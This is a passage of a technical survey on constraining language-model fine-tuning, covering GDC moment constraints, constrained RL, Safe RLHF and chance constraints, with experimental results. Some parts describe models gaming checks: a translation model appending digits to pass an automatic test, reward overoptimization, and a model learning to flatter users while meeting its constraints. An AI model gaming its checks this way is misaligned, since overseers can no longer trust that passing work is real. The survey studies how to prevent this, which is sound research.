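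In a second experiment, they added the method to DAPO and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter programming model. Its average score on four coding benchmarks was 25.2 percent before training, 29.3 percent with DAPO alone and 33.0 percent with the corrections. Training took 26.3 hours instead of 17.8, because the reference model had to write a correction for each answer. As the model improved, fewer answers benefited from correction, with the share below 10 percent late in training.

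This method protects the model only against errors that the reference model corrects and that lower the reward. Suppose a programming assistant starts adding insults to its comments while its code still passes every test. The reference model might remove the insults, but the corrected answer would earn no more reward than the original, so the filter would discard it. A KL penalty would at least penalize the insults, even if nobody had thought to look for them.

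## Moment constraints on chosen statistics

To use a moment constraint, a developer chooses a feature of the model's outputs and the average it should have, then trains the model to reach that average. For example, the developer might require that half of all generated biographies be about women. With a KL penalty, the developer instead chooses how strongly to penalize change and finds out after training how much the model changed. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) introduced a general method for applying moment constraints to language models, called Generation with Distributional Control (GDC).

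### Generation with Distributional Control

GDC starts with features, which are functions φ that assign a number to each text y. One feature might be 1 if the text is about sport and 0 otherwise, and another might likewise indicate whether the text mentions a woman. The developer sets a target average m for each feature. A target of 1 for the sport feature means that every text must be about sport. A target of 0.5 for the other means that half the texts must mention a woman, which constrains the distribution as a whole rather than each text.

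Many distributions meet such targets, including one that only ever produces the same two sentences about sport. From all of them, GDC picks the distribution p with the smallest KL(p‖π_ref). As long as the targets are attainable and not at the extreme of what is possible, p has the form

$$p(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\lambda\cdot\varphi(y)},\qquad \lambda\cdot\varphi(y)=\sum_i\lambda_i\varphi_i(y),$$

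with one number λ for each feature. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. A positive λ makes texts with the feature more likely, and a negative λ makes them less likely.

This formula is the optimum of KL-penalized RL with λ·φ in place of r/β, so texts with the same features keep their original proportions. Every distribution that meets the targets has the same average λ·φ, so the optimum is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. In GDC, the developer chooses the averages, which determine λ, whereas in RL the developer chooses the reward and β, which determine the averages. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, point out that a reward alone cannot express a 50 percent target, because it scores one text at a time. A reward for mentioning women would push the share of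 texts that mention them towards 100 percent.

For a single yes-or-no feature, tilting multiplies the odds by exp(λ), just as a reward gap multiplies them by exp(Δ/β) in KL-penalized RL. Raising a rate from 7.4 to 50 percent multiplies the odds by 12.5, so λ is ln 12.5, or 2.53, and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.65 nats. If the target is 0 or 1, λ is infinite, and p is the reference model with the forbidden texts removed.

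With several features there is usually no such formula, so GDC finds λ by importance sampling. It draws many texts from the reference model (20,000 in the experiments below), gives each text the weight exp(λ·φ(y)), and computes the weighted average of each feature. These estimate the feature averages under p, and the same texts can be reused for any λ. Gradient descent then adjusts λ until the estimates are close to the targets.

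The developer now has a formula for p but still no way to sample from it, because the formula scores complete texts and a language model writes one token at a time. GDC therefore trains a model π to approximate p by reducing the forward divergence KL(p‖π). It samples texts from a model q, which is the reference model at first, and raises the log-probability of each text in proportion to

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\lambda\cdot\varphi(y)}}{q(y)}.$$

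Texts that q produces too rarely compared with p get the largest weights. Whenever π gets closer to p than q is, π replaces q as the source of samples. This speeds up training most when the feature is rare, because the original model would almost never produce an example of it.

### The gender-balance experiments

Khalifa and colleagues tested GDC on GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), which they had first trained on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4 percent of the biographies it wrote were about women, judging by the pronouns. They set a target of 50 percent. In further experiments, they set targets for four professions at once, or combined the 50 percent target for women with a requirement that every biography be about someone in a particular profession. The table gives percentages of biographies for four of the six experiments.

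| Experiment | Feature | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Women only** | Women | 7.4 | 50 | 36.7 |
| **Four professions** | Art | 10.9 | 40 | 31.6 |
| | Science | 1.5 | 40 | 20.1 |
| | Business | 10.9 | 10 | 10.2 |
| | Sport | 19.5 | 10 | 11.9 |
| **Women, all in sport** | Women | 7.4 | 50 | 31.9 |
| | Sport | 17.5 | 100 | 92.9 |
| **Women, all in science** | Women | 7.4 | 50 | 28.8 |
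| | Science | 1.2 | 100 | 74.7 |

Every average moved towards its target, but those that had to move far fell well short. The fitting of λ may explain some of the shortfall. The team stopped adjusting λ once the total squared error was below 0.01, which allows an error of up to 10 percentage points when there is only one feature. The distribution GPT-2 was learning to imitate may therefore have had only about 40 percent women.

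The profession targets were also harder to meet than they look. They add up to 100 percent, but at least 57 percent of the original biographies belonged to none of the four professions. Unless many biographies counted under two professions, the model would have had to stop writing biographies outside these four.

The share of business biographies is the only figure that a constraint had to keep steady. If no biography counted in more than one category, the growth of art and science alone would have cut the business share to about 6 percent, but it stayed at 10.2 percent.

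The team also checked whether ordinary supervised training could meet a strict constraint. They sampled a million texts from GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing", and fine-tuned the model on all but 500 of them. These texts are samples from GDC's exact target distribution, but the version that best predicted the 500 held-out texts used the word in only 56 percent of its outputs. Versions that used it more often had begun to overfit. So the difficulty comes at least partly from the small model or the limited data, not just from GDC's training procedure.

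In 17 other experiments, every text had to contain a certain word or have a certain topic or sentiment. KL-penalized RL met the requirement slightly more often than GDC, but it was less stable and its outputs were less varied. When the requirement was very positive text, two sentences made up almost 80 percent of the RL model's 10,000 outputs. The optimum of the KL-penalized objective would not have favoured those two sentences so heavily, so this looks like another case where training failed to reach it.

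### Later work on the method

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues made GDC's training less noisy by subtracting Z from each text's weight. Since Z is the average weight when the texts come from π, a text that the model produces too often gets a negative weight, so training makes it less likely. With this change, the models met their constraints more closely and trained more stably on small batches.

*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) replaced the forward KL divergence in the training step with other divergences. No divergence was best on all thirteen tasks. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, often brought the model closer to the target distribution p than forward KL did, even as measured by forward KL.

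The original GDC only covered text generated without a prompt. *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2021) extended it by giving each prompt its own target distribution. In one experiment, T5-small, a small translation model, was trained to write numbers in French translations as digits ("2" instead of "deux"). Training with this method raised the share of translations that did so from 0.6 percent to about 70 percent, and translation quality hardly dropped. A model trained with plain RL appended all the digits to the end of each translation, which passed the automatic check but ruined the French. A model trained with RL and a KL penalty stayed so close to the original that it didn't learn to use digits.

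Even a 70 percent success rate is not enough if an output must never break the constraint. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) first trains a model towards the filtered distribution and then discards any output that still fails. Discarding alone would also work, but getting one acceptable output would take about 167 attempts on average at a success rate of 0.6 percent, compared with fewer than two at 70 percent.

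Kruszewski and colleagues used the same kind of filtered target, the reference model with its incorrect proofs removed, to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write formal mathematical proofs. They trained towards it with a range of divergences between forward and reverse KL. Models trained with divergences near reverse KL more often found a correct proof at the first attempt, while those trained nearer forward KL solved more of the 200 test problems at least once in 256 attempts. They warn that models trained nearer forward KL follow the checker less strictly, which does little harm in mathematics but could matter if the constraint were a safety policy.

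The largest language model in this line of work is Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, found that only 18 percent of its children's stories about a lawyer had a female lawyer. They tried two methods. One estimates λ from samples and then runs KL-penalized RL with λ·φ as the reward. The other never computes λ and minimizes

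$$\big\|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\varphi(y)]-m\big\|^2+w\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where a smaller w enforces the targets more strictly. GDC removed about 81 percent of the gender imbalance across professions. The RL version did slightly better, and the direct version removed up to 94 percent but moved the model further from the reference. The distance was still small, at less than 0.01 nats per token.

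### When moments specify the intended change

In all these experiments, the constraints specify what should change, and minimizing KL divergence is meant to protect everything else. It does not protect behaviour that tends to accompany the intended change in the reference model.

Suppose a developer wants a chat model to be informal. The reference model gives informal answers 10 percent of the time, and 30 percent of those contain a swear word. Of its formal answers, 2 percent do. Overall, 4.8 percent of its answers contain swearing. The developer sets a target of 90 percent informal answers and takes the KL-minimal solution. Tilting multiplies the probability of every informal answer by the same factor, so 30 percent of them still contain swearing, and the overall rate becomes

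$$0.9\times0.30+0.1\times0.02=0.272.$$

Swearing rose from 4.8 to 27.2 percent, even though the developer chose the solution closest to the original model. Adding a second constraint that holds swearing at 4.8 percent removes this side effect.

| | Reference model | Informality at 90 percent | Swearing also held at 4.8 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Informal answers** | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| **Answers with swearing** | 4.8% | 27.2% | 4.8% |
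| **Swearing among informal answers** | 30% | 30% | 5.3% |
| **KL divergence** | 0 | 1.76 nats | 1.93 nats |

The clean solution diverges from the reference model by 0.18 nats more, because it breaks one of that model's associations. Stronger anchoring makes this problem worse. Under a limit of 1.8 nats, the developer could still make 90 percent of answers informal, but only with extra swearing.

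Khalifa and colleagues prove that adding such a constraint later, starting from the distribution already found, gives the same solution as imposing both constraints at once. The old values of λ have to change when the features are correlated, although the paper's appendix suggests that they carry over unchanged. In this example, λ for informality has to rise from 4.39 to 4.68 to compensate for the new constraint on swearing.

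The developer cannot constrain everything that accompanies informality. Informal answers also contain more contractions, and holding those at their old rate would defeat the purpose. Someone has to notice the associated behaviours and decide which are unwelcome.

Training can also add side effects that the ideal solution would not have. Smith and colleagues trained an image model to draw six kinds of wild animal equally often. The imbalance fell by about two thirds, but some of the new images blended several animals, and about 8 percent showed an animal outside the wildlife category. Exact tilting only changes how often the model draws each kind of animal, so these faults probably came from imperfect training.

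### When moments specify what to preserve

A developer can also use moment constraints to keep certain averages where they were in the reference model while training on any reward or data, without a KL penalty. This leaves far more room for the intended change than a KL penalty does. In experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, for example, a KL penalty prevented a model from learning that plus means minus, but a constraint on refusals and answer length would not prevent this.

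Moment constraints also leave the model free to develop side effects that the chosen statistics don't measure. Suppose a developer holds the refusal rate and the average length fixed, and the reference model flatters the user in 2 percent of its answers. The reward model scores a flattering answer 0.01 higher than an otherwise identical plain one. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.01/0.1), or 1.105, and the rate rises only to 2.2 percent. With only the constraints on refusals and length, the optimal model flatters the user in every answer and still satisfies both constraints.

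Even a listed behaviour can change while its average stays the same. Suppose half of the test prompts are harmful and half are harmless. The reference model refuses all the harmful ones and none of the harmless ones, so its refusal rate is 50 percent. After fine-tuning, it refuses 70 percent of the harmful prompts and 30 percent of the harmless ones, so its refusal rate is still 50 percent.

| | Before | After |
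|---|---|---|
| **Refusals on harmful prompts** | 100% | 70% |
| **Refusals on harmless prompts** | 0% | 30% |
| **Average refusal rate** | 50% | 50% |

The model is now more dangerous and less useful, yet it still satisfies the constraint exactly. KL anchoring on the same prompts would measure a large change. If the original rates were 99.9 and 0.1 percent instead of exactly 100 and 0, the divergence would be at least 1.46 nats on each kind of prompt.

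Changes can cancel within a single kind of prompt too. Answers average 200 words if every answer is exactly 200 words long, but also if half are 10 words and half are 390. A second constraint on the average squared length would distinguish these cases. Smith and colleagues score a story as −1 for a male character, 1 for a female one and 0 if the gender is unclear, and require an average of zero. A model that wrote equal numbers of men and women would meet that constraint, and so would one that never revealed anyone's gender. The KL term makes the second behavior unlikely if the original stories usually state the gender.

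### Separate constraints for groups of prompts

The obvious remedy for the refusal example is to constrain harmful and harmless prompts separately. Both constraints then show a 30-point violation.

The first use of moments also needs a separate constraint for each group. In Gemma's stories, 18 percent of the lawyers are women. If 82 percent of the nurses were women, the average over the two professions would already be 50 percent, and a single constraint would require no change. Lawyers and nurses need values of λ with opposite signs, so Smith and colleagues gave each profession its own constraint. They trained one LoRA adapter on the sum of the losses.

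Changes can still cancel inside a group. A model may refuse more requests about drugs and fewer about weapons while its refusal rate over all harmful prompts stays the same. Finer groups would catch this, but they need more data. With 100 answers per group, an estimated rate near 50 percent has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so measuring 50 groups even that precisely takes 5,000 answers each time.

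Constraints on some groups don't reliably carry over to others. Smith and colleagues tested their model on six professions left out of training. The gender balance improved significantly in four and got worse in two. Since the same adapter acts on every prompt, a correction for lawyers can also worsen the gender balance in a profession that was already balanced or had too few men.

### The cost of many features

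If unlisted behaviour can move freely, a developer may want to list hundreds of features, but fitting λ becomes difficult long before that. Smith and colleagues simulated independent features, each with a rate of 50 percent and a target of 80 percent, using 100,000 samples from the original model. Their λ-based method worked well with up to about 10 features, but with more than 30, usually no λ met the targets on the samples.

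This happens because the number of useful samples falls as features are added. The average can reach 80 percent on every feature only if some samples have at least 80 percent of the features. With 30 features, about 72 of the 100,000 samples do. With 40 features, only about 9 do, and no weighting of so few samples is likely to give 80 percent on all 40 features at once. The problem also arose outside simulations, with two models that design proteins. The team had to cut the number of constraints from 99 to 15 before they could fit λ from 2,500 samples.

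The direct method avoids this step, and in the simulation it removed most of the error with up to 1,000 features. However, the resulting model was further from the original than it needed to be, and the excess divergence grew in proportion to the number of features. Constraining many moments therefore loses some of the protection that minimizing KL divergence was meant to provide.

Redundant features cause a smaller problem. If two features always have the same value, the developer can raise one λ and lower the other by the same amount without changing p, so the samples don't determine either λ. The developer can fix this by removing one of the features or by using the direct method, whose ideal solution is unique even with duplicates.

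### Conflicting and nearly unattainable targets

Some targets contradict each other. For example, no model can give 70 percent of its answers in under 50 words and another 50 percent in over 100. GDC has no solution in such a case, because its theorem assumes that at least one distribution meets the targets. The direct method still returns a model. With a very small w, it would settle near 60 and 40 percent, which minimizes the total squared error. The developer should check the achieved averages, because training finishes even when the targets conflict, and a compromise may be worse than dropping one target.

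Other targets are possible but so far from the original model that its samples give almost no information about them. If a feature appears once in a million texts, 20,000 samples have a 2 percent chance of including it. Without an example, the weighted average of the feature is zero for every λ, and the fitting cannot begin. The developer could first train on written examples or use prompts that bring out the behaviour, but must then choose which model to measure the final KL divergence from.

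Rare behaviour is also hard to reduce. In another simulation, Smith and colleagues tried to halve the rate of a rare outcome, using 100 samples per update. Their methods removed 80 to 90 percent of the error when the outcome had a rate of 1 percent, but only about half of it when the rate was 0.1 percent. At 0.1 percent, most batches contained no examples of the outcome, and the researchers expect larger batches to help. This difficulty matters for safety because developers often want to make an already rare harm even rarer, and they usually care more about an upper limit on its rate than about an exact average.

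## Constraints with thresholds

Instead of fixing an average exactly, a developer can set an upper limit and train for the highest reward that respects it. This requires a cost, which is a score for something unwanted, such as 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. If c is the cost and d is the limit, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\le d.$$

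Researchers call this constrained reinforcement learning. The general definition has no KL term, but most versions for language models include one.

### The Lagrange multiplier

The usual method turns the limit into a penalty whose weight changes during training. This weight, μ, is the Lagrange multiplier:

$$\min_{\mu\ge 0}\;\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mu\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]-d\big).$$

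Training alternates between two updates. An ordinary RL step improves the model, with r − μc as the reward. The program then estimates the average cost of the model's answers and adjusts the multiplier with a step size α:

$$\mu_{\text{new}}=\max\big(0,\;\mu+\alpha\,(\text{average cost}-d)\big).$$

Suppose the limit is 1 percent harmful answers, α is 1 and μ is 0.60. If 4 percent of the latest answers are harmful, μ rises by 0.03 to 0.63, and harmful answers lose more reward in the next step. If the rate then drops to 0.5 percent, μ falls by 0.005 to 0.625.

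For any fixed μ, the best policy is the usual KL-penalized optimum with r − μc in place of r, and this formula can be used to find the right μ. For example, if 5 percent of the reference model's answers are harmful, β is 0.1 and the limit is 1 percent, the right μ depends on how much extra reward the scorer gives to harmful answers.

| Extra reward for harm | Harmful answers with no penalty | μ that gives 1 percent | Harmful answers if μ is fixed at 0.665 |
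|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 5% | 0.165 | 0.007% |
| **0.5** | 89% | 0.665 | 1% |
| **1** | 99.9% | 1.165 | 60% |

### What a threshold adds to a fixed penalty

A fixed penalty can reach the same optimum as a limit, but only if the developer picks the right weight in advance. In the example, a weight that works for one scorer leaves 60 percent of answers harmful with another. With a limit, the developer chooses the acceptable rate of harmful answers, and the weight is adjusted during training to meet it.

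The multiplier μ can also fall to zero. If an intended change raises the rate of harmful answers from 0.1 to 0.8 percent and the limit is 1 percent, the best μ is zero. The constraint then doesn't affect the optimum, and the task gradient is the same as it would be without the constraint. A threshold therefore leaves the intended change unpenalized up to the limit, whereas a fixed penalty keeps pushing the rate down however low it is, and a KL penalty applies to even a small departure from the reference model.

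Fine-tuning may use up the room below the threshold in ways the developer did not want. If 0.1 percent of the reference model's answers are harmful but harmful answers earn an extra reward of 0.5, the optimal model under a 1 percent limit gives harmful answers exactly 1 percent of the time, which satisfies the constraint but is ten times the original rate. The limit should therefore be close to the rate the developer would accept, or to the reference model's rate if any increase would be a side effect.

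### Why multipliers lag and oscillate

The multiplier μ responds only after the average cost has changed. While the cost is above the limit, μ keeps growing. By the time the cost has fallen to the limit, μ may be higher than necessary, which makes the model more cautious than the developer asked for. μ then shrinks until the cost exceeds the limit again.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows with a simple class of problems that this cycle need not die out. In the smallest case, one player changes x to raise xy, while the other changes y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. With a step size of 0.1, the point (x, y) circles the solution about once every 63 updates and ends each circle about 37 percent further from it.

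Guarantees for the plain method therefore usually concern the average of the policies visited during training, but a developer normally deploys the last one. Reproducing the average would mean storing many versions of the model, including some that violate the limit, and choosing one at random for each request. Convergence can also be slow. One result for averaged policies bounds the violation in proportion to K^(−1/4) after K updates, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many updates.

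Li and colleagues add a trial step to each update of the policy and the multiplier. The real step then uses the gradients computed at the trial point. In the xy problem, a correction of this kind makes the point spiral inward. Li and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to the optimum if training can set the probability of every answer separately. For a neural network, they prove only that the last policy ends up near the optimum, at a distance that depends on estimation errors and on which policies the network can represent.

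### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) applied constrained RL to a chat model. Paid annotators ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model was trained to give harmful answers positive scores and safe answers negative ones.

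They first wrote the constraint so that every possible answer had to have a cost of zero or less. A language model gives every answer some probability, however small, so it can't satisfy that condition exactly. They replaced it with a limit on the average cost and updated the multiplier by

$$\ln\mu_{\text{new}}=\ln\mu+\alpha\,\mu\,(\text{average cost}-d).$$

In the third round of training, μ started at 1, α was 0.04 and the limit was −3, which is well inside the safe range. An average cost of −1 would exceed the limit by 2, so ln μ would rise by 0.08 and μ would become 1.083. If the average cost were −5, μ would fall to 0.923.

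This rule keeps μ positive but can make it slow to recover. Once μ has dropped to 0.1, the same excess of 2 raises it by only 0.8 percent, and returning to 1 would take more than 110 updates. The program also estimates the cost with a moving average, which adds some delay.

Safe RLHF uses a KL penalty as well as a cost limit. The training code sets β = 0.1, adds half of the penalty to the reward and half to the cost, and divides the combined objective by 1 + μ. The strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward is therefore β(1 + μ)/2, which is 0.1 when μ is 1 and 0.2 when μ is 3. Because μ rises when the model is too harmful, the method then strengthens both the penalty on harm and the general pull towards the reference model. A supervised loss on ordinary instructions also helps to preserve behaviour.

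Each of the three rounds uses the previous round's model as its reference, so the KL penalty doesn't directly limit how far the model moves from the original over all three rounds.

Human annotators judged 53.08 percent of the original Alpaca-7B model's answers to the team's test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 percent of the final model's answers after three rounds. The final model also scored higher for helpfulness. The improvement can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because before the second and third rounds the team also searched for new prompts that produced harmful answers and added them to the training.

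Comparing Safe RLHF with seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100, better isolates the effect of the multiplier. Weights of 0.5 and below favoured helpfulness too strongly, and weights of 5 and above favoured harmlessness too strongly. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but GPT-4 judged the improvement smaller than Safe RLHF's. A finer search between those weights might have narrowed the gap.

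### Limits on the reward itself

A threshold can also stop training from pursuing a flawed reward too far. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's words matched a human reply, and another measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They also evaluated the model with an average of other measures of text quality and diversity. As each reward increased, this evaluation score first rose and then fell. They call the reward level at which the score peaks the proxy point.

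The two rewards were correlated, so the best combination of reward values differed from the pair of peaks found by training on each reward alone. The team used that combination as the thresholds and tried four constrained versions of PPO, a standard RL algorithm.

| Version | Objective | Condition on each reward |
|---|---|---|
| **All-PPO** | Maximize the weighted rewards | At most its proxy point |
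| **μ-PPO** | Minimize KL from the reference model | At least its proxy point |
| **ξ-PPO** | Minimize KL from the reference model | Exactly its proxy point |
| **PPO-SAT** | None | Exactly its proxy point |

With an "at least" constraint, the multiplier drops to zero once the reward is high enough, but that reward may keep rising because it is correlated with the other reward. An "exactly" constraint can push it back down. ξ-PPO solves the same kind of problem as Generation with Distributional Control, in which the developer sets the average values of chosen features. In ξ-PPO, those features are the rewards.

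Moskovitz and colleagues report that constraints improved the evaluation score. To find the thresholds, they had to measure that score repeatedly, first across several training runs and later within a single run. In practice, a developer would need to replace the score with human ratings or some other trusted evaluation.

### Changes since 2023

Much of the later work tries to make Safe RLHF more reliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and replaces the ordinary constraint with one that the model should satisfy with high probability. In *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), Wei, Guo and colleagues bound the constraint violation in terms of errors in the preference data. Their method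 learns directly from comparisons, so it needs no separate cost model. It still limits an average and includes a KL penalty.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the moving multiplier with a fixed weight that applies only above the limit:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mu\,\max\big(0,\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]-d\big).$$

A large enough penalty weight μ provably keeps the violation small at the optimum. If the highest and lowest possible rewards differ by R, breaking the limit can raise the reward by at most R, so the violation at the optimum can't exceed R/μ. With R = 1 and μ = 100, the bound is 0.01. The penalty removes the lag, but it switches on and off abruptly at the limit, and training may not reach the optimum.

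*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the original multiplier rule to models that handle images as well as text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) freezes the model's weights and trades reward against cost while the model generates its answer. Freezing the weights rules out side effects that spread through shared weights in training, but choosing different answers can still have side effects.

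### Average, fraction and every example

A limit on an average still allows severe failures on some prompts. Let Δ be the amount by which fine-tuning lowers the log-probability of a safe answer. A Δ of 0.5 nats makes the answer 39 percent less likely. If no prompt improves and the average Δ is at most 0.05, almost 10 percent of prompts can still have a Δ above 0.5, because 10 percent of 0.5 is 0.05. The share can be higher if other prompts improve, because their gains offset the losses in the average, as happened with refusal rates.

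| Constraint | Condition | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| **Average** | The mean of Δ is at most ε | Large failures that other prompts offset |
| **Chance** | At most a fraction α of prompts have Δ above τ | Failures of any size within that fraction |
| **Pointwise** | Every prompt has Δ of at most ε | Failures on prompts outside the training set |

A pointwise constraint is the strictest of the three, and one mislabelled or contradictory example can make it impossible to satisfy. A chance constraint tolerates a few such examples. The right choice depends partly on how severe the harm is. An average constraint may be enough to limit a slight loss of politeness, but not to prevent instructions that could get someone killed.

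### A limit on the fraction of failures

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, apply a chance constraint to supervised fine-tuning. They take n safe answers and require that

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf{1}\{\Delta_i>\tau\}\;\le\;\alpha,$$

where the indicator **1** is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments τ is 0.1 and α is 0.05, so at most 5 percent of the safe answers may lose more than 0.1 nats.

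The indicator jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, so it gives gradient descent no direction. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a ramp that is never below it:

$$g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max\big(0,\;1+s(\Delta_i-\tau)\big)-\alpha\;\le\;0,$$

where s sets the slope. Any model that satisfies this condition also satisfies the original one. An example that only just exceeds τ adds about 1 to the sum, as before, but one that exceeds it by a wide margin adds more.

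The main experiments use s = 10. Then 1 + 10(Δ − 0.1) is simply 10Δ, and the condition becomes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max(0,\Delta_i)\le 0.005.$$

In practice, the method therefore enforced a very strict limit on an average in which improvements on some answers can't offset declines on others. Every answer that has become less likely gets the same weight in the gradient, whether the drop is slight or severe. A steeper ramp or the paper's exponential alternative would give more weight to the worst cases.

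#### The gradient correction

The method has no multiplier that builds up over time. At each step it computes the ordinary fine-tuning direction, −∇L, and keeps it if

$$\nabla g\cdot(-\nabla L)\le-\kappa g.$$

The left side is the rate at which the step would raise g, and the right side is the rate allowed. If the step would raise g too fast, the method makes the smallest change that restores the condition:

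$$-\nabla L-\mu\,\nabla g,\qquad \mu=\frac{-\nabla g\cdot\nabla L+\kappa g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}.$$

The constant κ determines how fast g may approach zero. In the experiments, κ is one divided by the learning rate, so a single step may bring g all the way to zero, but a linear estimate of g after the step must not exceed zero.

An example model has two weights, where −∇L is (1, 1), ∇g is (0, 2), the learning rate is 0.1 and κ is 10. Only the second weight affects safety.

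| g before the step | Direction of the step | Estimated g after the step |
|---|---|---|
| **−0.2** | (1, 1), unchanged | 0 |
| **−0.05** | (1, 0.25) | 0 |
| **0** | (1, 0) | 0 |
| **0.05** | (1, −0.25) | 0 |

The first weight, which affects only the task, moves at full speed throughout. The gradient projection that Azarbal and colleagues tested also removes part of the task gradient, but does so at every step, even when no limit is near.

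The guarantee that g stays below zero holds only with exact gradients and very small steps. The experiments estimated g from 10 safe answers at a time, too few to measure a 5 percent failure rate, and used an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight. The paper suggests a safety margin to allow for sampling noise.

#### Experiments with harmful data

Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first trained each model on 5,000 safe answers to produce its reference model. They then fine-tuned it for 20 passes through 1,000 examples, half from a task and half harmful answers. The tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news by topic and solving school maths problems.

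After training, each model answered 700 new harmful prompts. An answer was flagged if a classifier gave any category of harm a probability above 0.4. Another 200 test examples measured skill at the task. The comparison included seven other defences, among them Safe LoRA, which Azarbal and colleagues also tested, and SafeGrad, which resolves conflicts between the task gradient and the gradient of a KL-based safety loss. Each table cell gives the percentage of flagged answers, then the percentage of correct task answers. Results after fine-tuning are averages over three runs.

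| Model and task | Reference model | Plain fine-tuning | SafeGrad | Safe LoRA | Chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 4B, sentiment** | 35.0 / 94.0 | 54.6 / 97.3 | 44.5 / 96.7 | 36.3 / 95.2 | 34.0 / 95.7 |
| **Qwen 4B, news** | 35.0 / 89.0 | 54.5 / 89.0 | 45.0 / 88.8 | 35.8 / 89.8 | 34.0 / 92.7 |
| **Qwen 4B, maths** | 35.0 / 17.0 | 63.7 / 63.3 | 49.5 / 54.2 | 35.8 / 13.5 | 36.0 / 26.7 |
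| **Qwen 9B, sentiment** | 54.6 / 98.0 | 67.0 / 98.0 | 60.4 / 98.3 | 53.1 / 96.7 | 53.9 / 95.7 |
| **Qwen 9B, news** | 54.6 / 85.5 | 67.2 / 90.3 | 61.2 / 90.7 | 50.9 / 88.5 | 53.6 / 90.2 |
| **Qwen 9B, maths** | 54.6 / 25.0 | 68.1 / 30.0 | 61.3 / 31.7 | 50.1 / 25.8 | 54.8 / 32.5 |
| **Llama 8B, sentiment** | 78.6 / 83.0 | 91.0 / 99.5 | 83.1 / 100.0 | 79.4 / 87.8 | 77.6 / 98.5 |
| **Llama 8B, news** | 78.6 / 85.0 | 91.5 / 98.0 | 85.0 / 97.3 | 79.0 / 91.0 | 78.5 / 92.8 |
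| **Llama 8B, maths** | 78.6 / 17.5 | 89.4 / 35.5 | 82.4 / 35.8 | 77.8 / 17.3 | 79.4 / 26.8 |

With the chance constraint, the rate of flagged answers stayed within about one percentage point of the reference model's in all nine settings. Plain fine-tuning raised it by 11 to 29 points. Models trained with the constraint also learned the two classification tasks well.

With the constraint, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gained about 10 points in maths, compared with 46 under plain fine-tuning, and Llama's gain fell by about half. Blocking harmful examples doesn't explain the whole loss, because when only 5 percent of the data was harmful, the smaller Qwen model still reached only 39.5 percent in maths, compared with 66.5 percent under plain fine-tuning. SafeGrad reached 62.3 percent on the same data, with 41.5 percent of its answers flagged, compared with 38.6 percent under the constraint.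 Some developers might accept slightly more flagged answers for the higher accuracy. The very strict limit of 0.005 nats may be part of the problem, but looser settings were tested only on sentiment, where there was little accuracy left to gain.

The constraint also preserves the reference model's faults. The initial training on safe answers had raised the share of flagged answers from 43.4 to 54.6 percent in the larger Qwen model and from 55.3 to 78.6 percent in Llama. A model that stays at that level counts as a success because the method measures only losses relative to the reference model.

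The evidence that it controls the worst cases is weaker. In the larger Qwen model, the 90th percentile of the classifier's harm probability rose from 0.78 in the reference model to between 0.82 and 0.86, although the share of flagged answers barely changed. Also, none of the seven rival defences used the same gradient correction with a limit on an average, so the comparison can't show how much limiting failures helps compared with limiting an average.

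The correction roughly doubles the time per step because it needs a second gradient. A faster version with a moving multiplier came within 2 percentage points of the correction's task accuracy on the smaller Qwen model. Harm was similar after sentiment training but higher after the other two tasks.

### A multiplier for every example

*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) compares average and pointwise limits more directly. Its method gives each training example its own multiplier, which grows as long as that example violates its limit. A quadratic penalty on violations helps stabilize training. Because some limits may be impossible to satisfy, an optional relaxation lets each example exceed its limit in exchange for an added penalty.

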